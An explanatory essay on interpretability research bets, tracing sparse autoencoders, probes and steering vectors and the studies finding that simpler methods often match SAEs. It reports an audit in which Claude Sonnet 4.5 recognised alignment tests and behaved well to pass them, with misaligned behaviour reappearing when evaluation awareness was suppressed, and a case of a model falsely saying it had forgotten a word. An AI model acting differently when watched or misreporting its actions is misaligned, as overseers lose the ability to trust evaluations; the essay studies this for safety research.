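# Forecasting which interpretability research will pay off for AI safety

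## What is an interpretability research bet, and what counts as a payoff for safety?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside AI models. Engineers build a large language model using an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's outputs. This procedure doesn't produce an explanation of how the model works. Safety researchers want one because a model that behaves well in a test may act differently once it is in use.

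A research bet is a commitment of money, staff or computing power to a method before anyone knows how useful it will be. At the end of 2023, a funder of interpretability could choose among several methods, but had little evidence of how any of them would serve safety and would have to wait years to find out. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* is a debate from December 2023 about the part of the field that tries to work out a model's actual computation. One participant judged the work at that time very far from useful, but conceded that it is hard to be confident a new field will fail, since methods can become useful through slow improvement, so a funder who agreed with both points would still not know how much to spend.

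Much of the investment in a research bet is people's time. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, estimates that 30 to 60 full-time workers do pragmatic interpretability, which starts from a safety problem and uses the simplest method that works. It gives a figure of 100 to 200 for reverse engineering, the attempt to reconstruct how a model computes its answers. In a field of this size, a few dozen people who spend two years on one method are a substantial part of the whole effort, and they give up whatever other work they would have done in that time.

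A bet also needs a deadline. Without one, nobody can say that it has lost, and a method that is a reasonable bet over ten years can be a bad one over 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially within the next two to five, because it thought artificial general intelligence might arrive that soon. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a shift by Anthropic's team towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

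### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The network's layers transform this list one after another, and the numbers they compute along the way are the model's activations. You can picture the list as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension for each number.

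A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that researchers think the model represents internally. A feature could be a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or a security flaw in a piece of code. Neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model harder to read than it would be in the simplest arrangement, where each feature has its own neuron. Researchers have two hypotheses to explain why neurons respond this way.

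Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap. A space of several thousand dimensions has only that many directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but it has room for an enormous number that are almost perpendicular. Because the directions overlap, reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others, but this interference stays small as long as few features are present at once.

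Both remain hypotheses. A method that depends on them carries their risk as well as its own.

### Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and steering vectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. It is a form of sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that describe activations as sums of a few learned directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls the units "latents", which distinguishes them from the features researchers hope they represent. Many other papers call both "features".

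Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. In slightly lighter notation than theirs, the encoder takes an activation vector x and computes how strongly each latent i is active:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, aᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its activity, plus a constant vector c:

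x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training looks for the weights that make the following loss small on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which is the total latent activity multiplied by λ, a coefficient that researchers choose.

The number of latents an SAE uses to represent an activation depends partly on how its developers weight sparsity against accuracy. For example, an SAE might have three latents with directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), the same directions as encoder weights, and all constants set to zero. Given the activation x = (2, 0.5), the latents receive 2, −0.8 and −1.6, and ReLU leaves activities of 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns x̂ = (2, 0), with a squared error of 0.25. Another encoder could reconstruct x exactly by giving the first two latents activities of 2.375 and 0.625, but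 this raises the total activity from 2 to 3. The loss is the squared error plus λ times the total activity. With λ = 0.5, using one latent gives the lower loss, 1.25 against 1.5. With λ = 0.1, using two gives the lower loss, 0.30 against 0.45.

The largest of the three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. The team used the training loss as a proxy for quality because they had no gold standard, but the loss doesn't measure whether latents are meaningful, so they had to check separately whether the latents made sense to a human reader.

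A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations with labelled examples. To build one for dishonesty, a researcher collects honest and dishonest statements, records the model's activations x on each, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w · x + b is positive for the dishonest statements and negative for the honest ones. Probes take little compute to train, but they can only find properties that someone has thought of and labelled. A probe's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies the label, such as the topic of the statements.

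A steering vector is a direction v that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They replace the activations x with x + αv, where α sets the strength and sign. Researchers commonly compute v by running the model on a pair of contrasting prompts and taking the difference between the two sets of activations. Unlike probing, steering tests cause and effect because it changes the model's computation, but strong steering can also disturb behaviour that researchers didn't intend to change.

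An SAE needs no labels, so it may reveal things nobody thought to look for. But a researcher who already knows what to look for can often build a probe or a steering vector in much less time, and researchers have judged SAEs against these methods.

### Grades of payoff

In October 2024 Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who has persistently criticised the field for its lack of useful tools, sorted interpretability work into five tiers of rigour. In the lowest, which Casper called "pontification", researchers look at some results and declare that they have interpreted the model. In a higher tier, basic science, they derive a prediction from the interpretation and test it. Templeton and colleagues did this for a latent that seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 of the latent's activations against that description, and the strong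 activations closely matched it.

A toy demonstration goes further by performing a useful kind of task, under conditions that suit the method. Casper placed Golden Gate Claude in this tier, a version of the model in which Anthropic had turned up the Golden Gate Bridge latent so far that the model kept mentioning the bridge. For useful engineering, researchers must show that an interpretability tool does a useful task that other machine learning techniques do worse or cannot do at all. Casper thought interpretability work had barely reached this tier and gave one example, in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players. The top tier is net safety benefit, where a tool is useful and also reduces risk more than it advances AI capabilities. Casper knew of no work in this tier, and added that if none ever reached it, the whole field would have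 been a waste for safety.

A team can test whether a tool has moved from the toy demonstration tier to the useful engineering tier by running a fair comparison, which takes weeks or months. That kind of experiment can't establish whether the tool has a net safety benefit, because that depends on who uses it afterwards and for what.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) grades work on two dimensions instead. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify the action that their finding supports, and validation is how well they have tested whether the action helps. Grading these separately identifies papers with a precise recommendation that nobody has tried, a common case that a single ladder hides. The paper also defines an action strictly, as a decision that serves a goal outside interpretability and that people would not have made without the finding. Even at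 a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives. In mainstream machine learning, a new method has to show gains on established benchmarks, while an interpretability paper can be accepted for novelty alone. A funder can therefore learn little from publication about whether a method is getting closer to practical use.

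### Why good science can be a poor safety bet

*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (Marks, 2025) describes two ways a finding can disappoint. First, it may be illusory. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's classification, looked convincing until researchers found that the technique produced equally convincing pictures for an untrained network. Second, the finding may be true but unimportant. Marks gave an example from neuroscience, cautioning that its details might be wrong. Some neuroscientists have hoped for a truth serum, and the field has surely learned true things relevant to making one, but as far as Marks knew, that research has produced nothing that works better than alcohol.

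The second kind of failure is harder for a funder to see because every paper along the way can be correct. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception and to biological weapons, and warned against reading much into their existence. A model trained on text about lying will represent lying whether or not it lies. Finding a deception latent therefore doesn't show that it can serve as a lie detector, which would need to activate when the model deceives but not when it summarises a spy novel.

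Good science can also fail to pay off because other methods work better. Marks's *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* claims that standard machine learning is better than interpretability at handling any problem that people can readily detect from behaviour. If that is right, even a perfectly accurate account of such a problem's mechanism may not help fix it.

As a remedy, Marks proposed showing that an interpretability method beats other methods at a downstream task, meaning one that can be stated and scored without mentioning interpretability. An example is making a model more honest, as opposed to finding the circuit for honesty. For a fair comparison, the other methods should have the same resources. If the new method uses data about honesty, the comparison should include prompting the model with that data and fine-tuning the model on it.

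Marks's own work shows how easy it can be to miss a simple alternative to an interpretability method. He and his colleagues built SHIFT, a method for training a classifier to predict people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender, given only examples in which gender and profession went together. SHIFT found the units inside the model that seemed related to gender and switched them off. The team compared it with the only reasonable alternative they could think of under that constraint. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training on what remains is also competitive, and it requires no knowledge of the model's insides.

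Some people reject this way of judging research. In the comments on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one reader argued that talk of impact and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. Orgad and colleagues give an example from interpretability that partly supports the objection. A 2021 account of how certain layers of a language model store information recommended no action, but it later inspired practical methods for editing what a model has learned. So a funder has reason to pay for some work without a visible use. But Newton's example doesn't help a funder choose which unapplied theories to support, and a funder who expects dangerous systems within five years cannot wait for all of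 them to mature.

### Four things a forecast may be about

People who predict that a method "will work" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

- The method works as described. For an SAE this means that the latents correspond to features the model really uses. Basic science can settle it.
- The method beats baselines, a baseline being the simpler or established method that a new one must outdo. This takes a downstream task and a fair comparison.
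- Safety teams adopt it. Here the evidence is what people at AI companies and testing organisations do when they have a decision to make. Adoption can fail for dull reasons: Orgad and colleagues note that most methods demand specialist knowledge and direct access to a model's internals, which outsiders lack for the leading commercial models.
- The method lowers risk, so that some harm becomes less likely than it would have been. A tool can be in daily use and miss this mark, if it gives false reassurance or mainly helps developers build more capable systems.

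Confusing these four kinds of payoff leads to large errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has an 80% chance of working as described, a 40% chance of beating baselines if it works, a 50% chance of adoption if it beats them, and a 50% chance of lowering risk if teams adopt it. The chance of all four is 8%, so two forecasters who agree on every detail could report 80% and 8% for the same method if one is predicting only that it works and the other that it does all four. The four also don't have to happen in this order. A team may adopt a convenient tool that hasn't beaten any baselines, and a finding may reduce risk by changing how people train models without ever becoming a tool.

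In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Google DeepMind used as its leading example, the answers differ. Before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for evaluation awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

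The vector partly worked as described. It reduced the problem without removing it, though experiments of this kind always have to rule out the possibility that the intervention changed behaviour through some side effect. It was competitive with the alternatives, since SAEs did not beat it and the obvious conventional fix, sufficiently realistic test data, is very hard to make. It was clearly adopted, since it was used to audit a commercial model, Sonnet 4.5, before release. We don't yet know whether it lowered risk. The audit produced a more accurate number, but this made people safer only if it changed a decision, and Sonnet 4.5 was only a stand-in for the more capable models on which the technique will have to work.

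In early 2024, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that SAEs would find directions for abstract concepts in a large commercial model, which they did within months. It would have been wrong to predict that SAEs would be the best tool for a job like this audit. A safety team did go on to rely on a model's internals before a release, as a forecaster might have expected, but the method that made this possible needs only two prompts and a subtraction.

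## Why did so much of the field bet on sparse autoencoders?

Neurons, the obvious units for studying a language model, turned out to be hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) described one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If superposition explains such neurons, finding the directions of the overlapping features could make the model interpretable. SAEs seemed able to find those directions, and between September 2023 and July 2024 researchers scaled them from tiny research models to GPT-4.

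### The case for listing every feature

Anthropic's interpretability team gave its reasons for wanting such a method in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The team trained very small networks on artificial data, so they knew what the true features were. When features appeared often, each got its own neuron. As the team made features rarer, the networks began to share neurons between them. One network with five neurons and ten features used a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons for each feature.

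The team wanted to be able to claim that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone. Ordinary testing can't support such a claim because it covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could check the whole list and might notice dangers that nobody had thought to look for. This hope is known as enumerative safety. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) called it "an ambitious dream".

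Sparsity makes it conceivable to compile the list, even though the strengths of millions of features must be inferred from a few thousand activations. In the earlier example, three features had the directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). If a researcher observes the activation (−0.6, 0.8), the second feature could have produced it alone, at strength 1, but so could all three together, at strengths of 1.2, 2 and 1. Because features are rarely active together, the researcher can conclude that the single feature is much more likely to be the explanation.

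According to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies such problems, recovering the strengths of n possible features when at most k are active requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). With ten million features and 100 active at once, that expression is only about 1,150. Large language models have thousands of dimensions in each layer, so a list of millions of features is not absurd.

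If features are directions, few are active at once, and models use superposition, then a single tool that needs no labels could in principle list everything a model represents. These three premises were hypotheses, and the interpretability company Goodfire has since challenged the one about superposition.

Enumerative safety was also a demanding goal for the method. The list of features would have to be complete in every layer, since a missing feature could be the dangerous one. Each description would have to hold on inputs unlike those researchers used to write it, because dangerous behaviour may appear only in unusual situations. The reconstruction would have to be accurate enough that the error contained nothing important. Even with a perfect list, researchers would still have to show that the model doesn't use its features for deception to deceive people.

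In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah of Anthropic called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought it had a significant chance of not working. But the bet did not depend entirely on that idea. Bricken and colleagues listed more modest uses, such as monitoring a model for one particular feature or changing its behaviour in predictable ways, and these need only some good latents.

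### Small models in 2023

Anthropic's team had also considered training models without superposition, but gave this up after finding that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues explain why, using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose that four features are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for feature A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to both features, even though it is harder to interpret.

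That left methods for finding features after training. The team tried several classic algorithms for sparse dictionary learning and settled on SAEs, partly because they can handle billions of examples and partly because they are weaker than the alternatives. A stronger algorithm might extract information from the activations that the model cannot access, whereas an SAE closely resembles one of the model's own layers.

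Cunningham and colleagues, a group of five from outside the large AI companies, published first, in September 2023. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models, and a typical training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. To score a latent, they had GPT-4 read text that activated it and write a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, latents scored far above individual neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one. Scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

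The group also tested whether latents affect a model's output. They gave the model prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the shop. Alice gave a snack to", which it should complete with "Bob". They could push its prediction towards a different name with fewer edits to latents than to principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

Bricken and colleagues followed in October with a more detailed study of a simpler model, which had one layer and 512 neurons. They focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents. One team member rated the interpretability of neurons and latents without knowing which was which. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents, where anything above 8 meant quite interpretable. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. As a control, the team randomly shuffled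 the model's weights and trained another SAE on the result. Apart from latents for single tokens, they could make little sense of this SAE's latents, which suggested that the original ones reflected something the model had learned.

By the end of 2023, two groups had independently found that SAEs produced units that were easier to interpret than neurons. Both used models far too small to be dangerous, and neither had tested whether the latents helped with a safety task. Nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial model.

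### Commercial models in 2024

Researchers spent much of early 2024 improving the SAEs themselves. One fault was that the sparsity penalty pushes every latent's activity below the value that would best reconstruct the activations. In the earlier worked example with λ = 0.5, lowering the active latent from 2 to 1.75 makes the reconstruction worse but cuts the loss from 1.25 to about 1.19. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) fixed this by splitting the encoder into two parts. The first selects which latents are active, the second estimates how active they are, and the penalty applies only to the first. On models with up to seven billion parameters, this design needed about half as many active latents to reach a similar reconstruction accuracy.

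In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues answered the main doubt about the method by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet. The training loss fell as a power law as they used more computing power, which let them plan their largest run in advance. A curve like this appeals to funders because it means more money will reliably lower the loss, though it was a separate question whether a lower loss would bring any other benefit.

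The same paper gave the first good estimate of how far the field was from a complete list of features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the SAE with 34 million latents. An SAE tended to have a latent for a concept only if it was common enough in the training text. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with roughly a billion working latents. The team thought finding all the features would probably take much more computing power than training Claude had, and that the field would need far more efficient methods.

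In June OpenAI published SAEs trained on GPT-4, using a design called TopK. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) explains that TopK fixes the number of latents that can be active on each input. Researchers therefore no longer have to tune a penalty to get the sparsity they want. In July Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-made SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, so academics could study latents without paying to train their own SAEs.

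In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important problem, and that researchers had since made very significant progress on it. He also warned that most features might be too rare for anyone to ever find, and compared them to dark matter. SAEs were working better than ever by then, but enumerative safety looked unachievable without a large gain in efficiency.

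### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

The public saw much simpler evidence. Templeton and colleagues had found a latent that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they fixed the latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then briefly let the public talk to this modified model, called Golden Gate Claude. People could see, without knowing any mathematics, that researchers had found a concept inside a commercial model and strengthened it.

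The demonstration was good evidence that this latent affected the model's behaviour as its label suggested, but weaker evidence for the method as a whole. The team had picked the latent because its meaning was clear, and a latent held at ten times its normal maximum may not behave as it does in ordinary use.

It also left open whether anyone needed an SAE to do this. In a few case studies, the team compared latents with steering vectors computed from the same few examples that had led them to each latent. In most cases the steering vectors failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. The comparison covered only cases with very few examples, and the team wrote that it remained to be seen whether the latents' advantage mattered in practice.

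Another experiment in the paper was closer to what a safety team would want. When the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, it said it had. When they turned up a latent for openness and honesty, it answered accurately. The result comes from one prompt, so it shows that a latent can affect honesty but not how reliably it does so.

### How researchers measured progress

Researchers mostly judged an SAE by two numbers. One, called L0, is the average number of latents active on an input. The other, called loss recovered, measures how well the model still predicts text when researchers replace its activations with the SAE's reconstruction. It compares the damage from this replacement with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

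loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Bricken and colleagues reported that their main SAE recovered 79% of the loss added by setting activations to zero, and that one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. An SAE with a high percentage can still make the model substantially worse, because setting activations to zero may do enormous damage. If the normal loss is 3 and the loss with zeros is 13, an SAE that recovers 95% still raises the loss to 3.5. Cunningham and colleagues measured the damage directly and found that using the reconstruction in one layer of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40.

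These numbers made it easy to rank SAEs, but higher-ranked SAEs did not clearly have more readable latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raters judge the readability of 342 latents from gated and ordinary SAEs without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 2, gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers acknowledged that the field had no agreed way to assess whether latents were useful for downstream tasks, and used human readability as a plausible substitute.

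Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for August 2024 described automated tests of how readable latents are. In one, Claude looks at text that activates a latent and then guesses which of two new sentences also activates it. The newer SAE designs beat the original on these tests. However, the researchers had chosen which tests to rely on by checking which ones improved as the training loss improved, because they strongly expected a lower loss to mean better latents. Tests chosen this way are unlikely to show that the loss is the wrong target, even if it is.

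Researchers had good reason to worry about the target. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a later experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 latents at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50, even though using more latents normally makes reconstruction easier.

None of these measures involves a task that someone outside interpretability would want done. A latent for Arabic script can be rated highly without helping anyone detect deception. An average over thousands of latents also reveals little about the few that a particular task needs. The ratings mostly compared latents with neurons, but a safety team would have been choosing between an SAE and a linear probe, a steering vector or a well-written prompt.

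### How much effort went into SAEs

There seem to be no public figures for the staff or computing power that any laboratory gave to SAEs, so we have to infer the scale of the bet from indirect signs. The clearest is a progress update from the first half of 2024, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on SAEs. Anthropic's interpretability team made scaling SAEs a major priority for the eight months between its two large papers.

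Those papers list 24 and 26 authors. Some probably contributed only a little, but the numbers are large for a field in which 100 to 200 people worked full-time on reverse engineering, according to the 2025 survey. The bet also attracted researchers. Hoagy Cunningham, for example, led the September 2023 paper and co-wrote Anthropic's paper the following May.

In October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of SAEs, mostly on language. That total includes papers written after enthusiasm had cooled, so it is a better measure of how far the method spread than of spending in 2024. On this evidence, SAEs took up most of one leading team's agenda and a large part of another's for about a year.

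### Why the bet was sensible at the time

The early tests required few resources for what they could reveal. A small group with little computing power could check whether SAEs produced readable latents, and early work found that they did. Anthropic's one-layer study could have shown that the latents reflected the training text rather than the model, but its control with shuffled weights suggested otherwise. The Claude 3 Sonnet study could have shown that the method broke down on large models, but it did not. Each result gave funders evidence for increasing their support.

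The possible reward was also unusually large. A probe detects one property, but one SAE might serve hundreds of purposes, including some nobody had yet imagined, and other researchers could reuse it. Anthropic had already tried the main alternative, training models without superposition, and failed. Even a forecaster who gave enumerative safety a 5% chance of working could reasonably have supported a team to pursue it.

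These are good reasons for some teams to work on SAEs, but weaker reasons for so many to do so at once. Once Anthropic was training SAEs with millions of latents, another team improving reconstruction added less than the first had. Everyone would have learned something new from a comparison of SAEs with probes on a real task. That needed labelled data and a few weeks of work, far less than it took to train an SAE on a commercial model.

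## What happened when sparse autoencoders were compared with simpler methods?

Four groups published such comparisons between October 2024 and March 2025. They used SAEs to detect concepts in a model's activations, to steer its output and to remove knowledge from it, and in each case a simpler or more established method did at least as well overall. Later papers report better SAE results for steering and unlearning, but they have rarely retested the methods that had beaten SAEs.

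### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described a test of SAEs, their own favoured method. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something possible that was hard before. They wanted a task that they could score objectively, that other people cared about and that might suit SAEs, so they chose detecting whether a user's request is harmful.

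They expected SAEs to do better on requests unlike the training data. A dense linear probe gives a weight to each of the thousands of numbers in an activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE latents is less able to do this. If those latents stood for concepts such as danger or violence, the probe should keep working when the wording of requests changed.

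The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, both public datasets. The team paired some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also turned some harmful text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets and used two jailbreaks that the team had held back from training. A request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

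The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse out of distribution, where the team had hoped it would outperform the dense probe.

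The researchers suspected that the SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on ordinary text and not on the model's replies in conversation. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data helped about as much as retraining them from scratch, but closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar examples, but by 0.048 out of distribution. A probe that scores 0.999 misranks about one pair of harmful and harmless examples in a thousand, and a drop of 0.048 raises that to about one in 20. Part of the problem, then, was that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar inputs.

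The linear probe was nearly perfect, so an SAE could at best match it in this test. SAEs had also helped the linear probe. While preparing the data, the team noticed that a latent for question marks separated the two training datasets very well, because only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and other accidental clues, which might otherwise have misled the probe. Smith and colleagues cut back their SAE research that month. They found this result disheartening but not enough on its own to justify the decision, and they pointed to similar failures elsewhere.

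### A larger test of probing

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) covered far more concepts by collecting 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

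The comparison simulated a practitioner choosing among several methods. The researchers trained five standard kinds of classifier, including logistic regression (the usual way to fit a linear probe), and kept whichever did best on a validation set. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options, and compared how well the chosen classifiers did on separate test data. Picking the winner on the test data would have made SAEs look better than they were, because a few out of many SAE probes will score well by luck.

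With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe won the validation round on 14 of the 113 tasks, but having SAEs available slightly lowered the average test score. The group had expected this, since an ordinary probe needs little help under such conditions. They therefore made the tasks harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data.** They cut the number of training examples to as few as two.
- **Class imbalance.** They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
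- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- **Covariate shift.** On eight tasks they changed the test inputs, for example by translating them into another language.

SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. The validation set is unreliable for choosing between probes when labels are noisy or inputs have shifted, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those cases. The SAE probe did not help with noisy labels, and it often generalised worse to shifted inputs.

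One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent whose description mentioned living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The description fitted the English examples, but nothing in it indicated that the latent would fail in French.

Newer SAE designs did not clearly help either. The group tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including the gated and TopK SAEs, on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The more recent ones did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Researchers reported steady gains in sparsity and reconstruction over the same period.

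### Why apparent wins disappeared

In October 2024, a team at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting the misuse of biology. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for reasons their own results differed. Anthropic's team had used a single dataset, which may have been one of the few on which SAE probes outperform simpler methods. The two groups had also combined information across tokens differently.

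Evidence of misuse can be spread over a long prompt, so Anthropic's team recorded the highest activity that each latent reached on any token. For the baseline, they likewise recorded the maximum of each number in the activations across tokens. This can put the baseline at a disadvantage, because the individual numbers in an activation usually mean nothing by themselves, and taking their maxima can erase a concept.

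Suppose each activation has two numbers and a concept has the direction (1, −1). A prompt whose tokens have activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) contains the concept, because the first token scores 2 along that direction. A prompt with (2, 2) and (0, 0) does not, because both tokens score 0. Taking the maximum of each number across tokens turns both prompts into (2, 2), so a classifier that uses only these maximums can't tell them apart. A latent for the concept would have a maximum of 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second.

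Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to look at. If xₜ is the activation vector at token t, its score for the prompt is

score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), with wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Training finds both v, the concept's direction, and q, which determines how much each token counts. SAE probes that used only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token and the baselines could not, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could too. More than half of the apparent gain had come from letting the SAE probes use more of the text than the baselines.

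The group's own discoveries also looked less significant after comparison with a simpler method. The output of one latent for ungrammatical text repeatedly differed from the labels in a well-known dataset of grammar judgements, and the latent was often right. The judgements of a panel of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels. The researchers later found that logistic regression revealed the same kind of error. The latent was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones.

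The researchers used another latent to discover that the AI-written texts in a dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They could also have learned this by running logistic regression over other text and seeing what activated it most. In both cases they tried the simpler method only after finding the result with an SAE, and a team that had stopped before trying it would have reported a success for SAEs.

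### Does probing test SAEs fairly?

Marks thought that researchers had chosen some of their downstream tasks badly, and objected to DeepMind's interpretation of its probing experiment. Marks argued that even if an SAE perfectly decomposed activations into understandable latents, a probe restricted to a few of those latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe. On this view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which could be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs.

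Another reader of DeepMind's post argued that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a human-defined concept when clean labels are available. The SAE may have found the model's own, slightly different version of harmful intent, which the reader called "schmarmful" intent. A latent for that version would score worse against human labels but might be more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. The reader suggested testing this, for example by predicting partway through a prompt whether the model would refuse.

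Smith and colleagues had already conceded some of this, saying they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE might represent misleading correlations as faithfully as real signals. But a member of the team replied to Marks that while doing slightly worse than the probe would have been acceptable, the large gap was still a bad sign because it implied that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

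Marks's argument is convincing about sparse probes, but it doesn't cover the dense probe that DeepMind trained on the SAE's reconstruction. That probe could use everything the SAE had kept, and it still lost 0.048 out of distribution, which wouldn't have happened if the SAE's decomposition were complete. The French "living room" result is harder to interpret, because the model may have a separate feature for the English phrase.

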